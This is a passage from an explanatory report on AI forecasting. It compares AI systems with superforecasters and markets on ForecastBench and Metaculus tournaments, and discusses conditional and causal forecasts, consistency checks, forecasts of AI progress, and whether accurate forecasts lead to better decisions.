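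Dominus calculated that, as of 11 August 2026, an entrant who submitted the supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index for market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6, so both seem to have added something beyond the price. Three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying the price would have. The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Without it, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they typically scored 68.1, less than if they had copied it.

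A stricter test checks whether an entrant's lead over the market could be luck. Dominus ran this test on 527 entrants and corrected for the number of tests, since a few of so many entrants will look good by chance. After the correction, 442 were demonstrably worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Before the correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters appeared demonstrably better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus estimates that chance alone would have produced about two such results.

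Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its comparison group before it had any scores. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute drew attention to it in July for its high score on market questions, and many of the same questions must be in the August data.

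The test is also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. It compares forecasts with the price on the day of the deadline, which is ten days newer than the price entrants received and on average 0.008 Brier points more accurate. The institute considers this the right comparison because entrants could use their search tools to look up the latest price. But an entrant that fails to beat the newer price may still have beaten the one it was given.

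Copying the market price doesn't by itself undermine the comparison with people, because the superforecasters saw the price too. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% looked about right. Cassi uses the price openly. When its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01. The market half of ForecastBench therefore measures how well people and machines improve on an existing forecast. It is a much weaker measure of how they would do on questions without a market price.

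Any quoted score also needs a date. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* correctly reported 80.3 for superforecasters on market questions and 75.8 for the best AI. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The average question had become harder, and the institute adds the average question difficulty to everyone's score before converting it to the index. This doesn't affect rankings on any one day, but comparing the April human score with Cassi's August score would suggest a human lead that no longer existed.

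### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus has Pro forecasters and bots answer the same new questions at about the same time, which avoids the problems of an old human baseline and a visible price. It began these tournaments in 2024 under the name AI Benchmarking and now calls them FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026, when 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them.

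The Pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, which is much closer to the way Good Judgment says superforecasters should work. The bots had only the last hour and a half, and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only questions that the Pros hadn't answered, to avoid choosing bots that had just been lucky on the questions used for the comparison. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

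The head-to-head score for a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29.

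| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The bots would score about −20 if they gave 57% to outcomes that the Pros gave 70%, and about −1.25 if they gave 69%.

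For the first year the bots showed no sign of catching up, and Metaculus found their loss in the second quarter of 2025 highly statistically significant. By the next comparison, in spring 2026, the gap had nearly closed. The intervals for those two tournaments don't overlap, so the improvement was real. The further change in summer was far too small to distinguish from chance.

In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' record of winning every quarterly competition "by a large margin". Metaculus had used the same words in *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of its earlier analyses. The phrase fairly described most of the results then available, but the newest of those came from a tournament held a year earlier. Metaculus published the spring 2026 results on 2 September and the summer results on 1 December, and neither set supports the claim.

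Although the Pros and the bots nearly tied in spring, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if the teams had an equal chance of winning each one. The overall result was close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but led by 3.5 points on numerical ones. That fits AI's strong results on ForecastBench's dataset questions, though splitting 99 questions by type leaves very small samples.

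Individual rankings look better for people. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. But each Pro could see what the other nine thought before settling on a forecast, while the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so the rankings probably overstate how well a Pro working alone would do against a bot. The rankings are also noisy. In spring, the best Pro averaged 25.3 points per question against the field and the best bot averaged 20.5, but the 95% intervals overlapped widely.

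### Why a bigger team of bots did worse

Combining forecasts usually helps, but small teams of the best bots did better than large teams. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.5 alone, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at around 50 bots.

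One likely reason is that a median reflects the majority of a team's forecasts, and most members of a very large team were much weaker than the top ten. Bots may also make similar mistakes. Nine of the ten best-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey in spring used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. Errors partly cancel when forecasters err in different directions, but adding another bot that uses the same model and the same news corrects very little.

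Extra computing power seems to help more when models use it for reasoning. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and each scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question at high effort and 4.6 at standard effort.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and AI systems compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, people came first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* called the two sides statistically tied, since luck plays a large part in such contests. In the summer Cup, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won before, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

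Fifty questions are too few to identify the best forecaster, so the number of AI systems near the top is better evidence than who won. On 20 August, while the summer Cup was still under way, AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches and didn't think they proved AI equal to human forecasters. But he now thought the best language models were close to the best people on social and political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete.

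He credits this mainly to the amount of research an AI can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it can look up and calculate many things that a person would have to judge by feel. Its weaknesses include being unable to open some web pages and being overconfident in its own reasoning.

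## Whether accurate forecasts improve decisions

Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, but a minister or manager usually wants to know what will happen if they take a certain step, such as signing a treaty or closing a factory. Finnveden valued conditional forecasts for this reason, though even a completely accurate one can be bad advice.

Alexander illustrates the problem with an election and the economy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a downturn will have begun by election day. Voters blame the government for downturns, so the opposition has an 80% chance of winning if there is one and 20% if there isn't. The chance of a recession the next year is 60% after a downturn and 10% otherwise, whoever wins.

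Out of 100 such elections, the opposition would win 50. Forty of those wins would come during a downturn, and 24 of them would be followed by a recession, as would one of the other ten. Of the 50 elections the opposition lost, ten would come during a downturn, and six of them would be followed by a recession, as would four of the other 40. The correct conditional forecast is therefore a 50% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses. A voter who used this forecast to decide how to vote would think that electing the opposition raises the risk by 30 percentage points, when it does not raise it at all.

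Asking separately about elections with and without a downturn exposes the mistake, because the chance of recession is then the same whoever wins. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional forecasts like these. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but only somewhat expensive for an AI. The method can't correct for a factor that nobody thought to include, and including the wrong one can hide a real effect. For example, if the new government would cause a recession by raising taxes, a forecaster who held taxes constant would miss it. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but he knows of no studies of how well it works.

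FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate tool when they control the condition, such as which supplier to pick. That tool treats the choice as an intervention and forecasts the outcome under each option. This is the right question to ask, but the customer will pick only one supplier and never learn how the others would have done.

AI may also be weak at ordinary conditional forecasts. According to Alexander, the institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't entirely understand the concept. Alexander gives no figures, and models have improved a lot since. The researchers expected this ability to improve gradually. In November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at it than top superforecasters and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They are working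 on a benchmark that should measure it better within a few months.

### Replaying the same world

The institute tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) give forecasters a report on a game at turn 60 and ask, for example, whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test a causal forecast, they copy the saved game, change one thing and let the computer play on. Because they made the change themselves, no third factor can explain it.

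The experiments so far have tested two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Nine models from 2025 forecast the altered games. Telling the models about the change improved every model's forecasts, bringing them closer to the outcome by an average of 0.013 to 0.062, depending on the model.

The models may still have forecast badly. In a check on Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with an empty condition and 0.360 when the condition was the real change of government. Lee and colleagues take this to show that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if". But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Knowing about the change could have improved the models' forecasts a little and still left them far from the truth.

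Luck can also heavily affect the result when each version is played only once, since a civilisation might do worse as a republic because it lost a battle it would usually have won. Lee and colleagues call the present tests demonstrations and suggest replaying each starting position many times to see how often a change causes a given outcome. The computer players follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them might not carry over to predicting people, who adapt.

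Mantic has made forecasts of this sort about real companies. In November 2026, Thinking Machines published Mantic's forecasts of 2027 revenue and earnings per share for every company in the S&P 500, under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. Mantic forecast each figure both as if the scenario happens and as if it doesn't, which makes about 100,000 forecasts (500 × 2 × 50 × 2). Nobody can score them until the companies report their 2027 results. Even then, half can never be scored, because each scenario will either have happened or not. An investor preparing for a scenario mainly wants to know how much it would change a company's results, but that difference can't be observed because each company will report results only for what actually happened.

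### Questions worth answering

A forecast helps with a decision only if it could change the decision. For example, a $1 million precaution that would prevent a $10 million loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 10%. Correcting a forecast from 12% to 8% would change that decision, while a larger correction from 30% to 20% would not. Benchmarks don't measure this difference because they score only the accuracy of forecasts, not their effect on decisions.

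Good Judgment gathers question topics from decision-makers and says that forecasting otherwise risks becoming a parlour game. It sells this service, but the concern is fair. Mantic estimates that the major prediction markets cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues once sports, crypto and bets on what someone will say are excluded.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how much more informative forecasting questions could be. Between 2022 and 2023 it interviewed experts to find events that would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts, which the institute used to calculate how informative the answer to each question would be. Questions from the interviews that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p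 = 0.025). With only eight forecasters, the exact multiple means little. The measure also depends on how the forecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how they should change them.

### Adding to what the market knows

Even on an important question, a forecast may give a decision-maker no new information. The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, using a backtest that started in November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market, partly because it relied on the market. Its reasoning about the April 2026 meeting includes the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which anyone following the central bank can already see for free.

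Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data* reports a newspaper's finding that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions in 2024–2025. The Fed normally sets rates eight times a year, so this covers only about 16 decisions. The differences can also be small in practice. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. A forecast of 92% gets a Brier score of 0.006 when the event happens, where 0 is perfect, and few people would act differently at 92% than at 100%.

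An AI model that is less accurate than a market can still improve the market's forecast if it doesn't just copy it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a market puts the chance of a rate cut at 70% and a model puts it at 55%. If a forecaster gives the model a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. That has a better expected score than 70% whenever the true chance is below 68.5%, so the model can greatly overestimate the market's error and still help, as long as it is right that the market's forecast is too high.

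More generally, let e be the market's error (its price minus the outcome) and d the model's disagreement with the market (its forecast minus the price). Tiwari and colleagues show that, with the best weight, adding the model improves the average Brier score by

(average of d × e)² / (average of d²)

This is zero if the model's disagreements have nothing to do with the market's errors, however large they are.

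Tiwari and colleagues tested whether AI models could improve existing forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models. They used four open models without web search on 4,974 settled questions. The best model scored 0.095 on its own, and the existing forecasts scored 0.076 after calibration (lower is better). Combining them lowered the score to 0.073, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). On a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar, but the interval included zero.

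The models helped most where few people had taken part. Their total weight was about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Today's best systems are much stronger than these models and might add more. Showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved what they could add. The AI in the Federal Reserve test might therefore have been more useful to someone watching the market if it hadn't looked at the market, even with a worse score of its own.

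### Distant events

Many decisions depend on events years away, whose outcomes will be known too late to help anyone choose a forecaster. In early 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that the benchmark's longer-range questions, which need more judgement, had not yet resolved.

Freeciv provides a faster but artificial test. The nine models' average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 for 150 turns and 0.264 for 210. At the two longer ranges, the models would have done better by saying 50% every time. They were also far too confident that nothing would go badly wrong. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which models named an amount of gold that they thought a treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest ranges, treasuries fell below it about half the time. If models make the same mistake about the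 real world, they will be least reliable about the disasters people most want to prepare for.

Researchers can check whether forecasts are logically consistent before the outcomes are known. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is wrong. A bettor could sell the forecaster a $1 contract on each candidate for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and others proposed consistency tests for AI forecasters in 2024. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report that when a system using GPT-5.1 and web search forecast each question separately, its forecasts for an event and for the opposite event still often failed to add up to 100%. The squared difference between the total and 100% averaged 0.047, about what a forecaster would get if the two forecasts always added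 up to 78% or 122%.

To reduce inconsistency between forecasts, Yuan and colleagues have a language model write related questions for each original one, such as its opposite or a stricter version. The system forecasts all of them, and a small trained model then uses the forecasts and the reasoning behind them to revise each one. This reduced inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Simply moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%, compared with 9.3% for the full method. Most of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning, since the gain also fell to 2.7% when the small model wasn't given it.

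Checking whether forecasts are consistent is a limited substitute for checking them against outcomes. A forecaster who gives war a 90% chance and peace a 10% chance is consistent, and so is one who gives the reverse. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy on questions from May to July 2026, so their results don't show that a more consistent forecaster is also more accurate about 2040.

### Forecasting AI itself

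Alexander argues that forecasts of AI progress could influence decisions unusually fast, because many people who work on AI safety already take forecasting seriously. But forecasters have predicted AI progress badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

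The worst forecasting error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave this only a 5% chance of happening that year.

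Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Several systems had probably matched that score by July 2026.

These misses are correlated. Todd, whose own forecasts were also too slow, explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so many of his numbers were a compromise between the faster trend and the older one. Anyone who made that mistake would have been too slow on almost every benchmark. Forecasters would be rash to correct for it by always expecting more, because most of them rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and some people overestimated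 the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their own scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

### Forecasts in use

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether AI helps people forecast. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six figures for the end of that year, such as the rouble's exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Some could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often things usually happen. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

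People with the good assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and people with the deliberately biased one had 28% less. The difference between the two was not significant. Excluding a single question about Bitcoin changed the reductions to 41% and 29%, though the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data. The control group also had an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how much AI helps compared with no AI at all.

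That was three years ago, and the best AI systems, working without human help, now forecast about as well as the best people. Good Judgment still keeps people involved in all its client work. It says language models haven't equalled its superforecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small. It uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports, and its clients include governments, so AI already contributes to some of the forecasting work that governments buy.

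AI forecasts have also entered public debate about American democracy. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. It also shows each system's reasoning and which questions have since resolved. Because the project's experts have tended to be too pessimistic, the page includes a corrected version of their forecasts. The page is useful for seeing where forecasters disagree, but it doesn't yet show who is best. Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July and could use six more weeks of news.

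None of this work measured whether anyone made a better decision. Schoenegger and colleagues measured forecast errors, and Tiwari and colleagues state that a better Brier score doesn't establish better decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving forecasts to randomly chosen decision-makers and comparing their results with everyone else's. They would need many similar decisions and an agreed way to judge the outcomes. A company choosing suppliers might meet these conditions, but a government considering a war does not.

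Harford suggests that people who buy a forecast could miss part of its value, which comes from making it. A good planning exercise gets experts and decision-makers to think through possible futures together. Tetlock and colleagues also found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. People who are simply given an AI forecast get neither benefit, though they could still use it as a starting point for the same discussion.

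Much of the money so far seems to come from finance. The investment firm Bridgewater develops its own forecaster, and Mantic raised $25 million in September 2026, according to Eclibra's AI-written article *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026). In Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and another claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders who lost money had less reason to report their results.

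If the profits are real, they are evidence of better decisions, since a trader has to decide what to buy. But a small trader can assume the trade won't affect the event, and so needs only an accurate probability. A government choosing a policy is trying to change what happens, so it needs a causal forecast of what would happen under each option.
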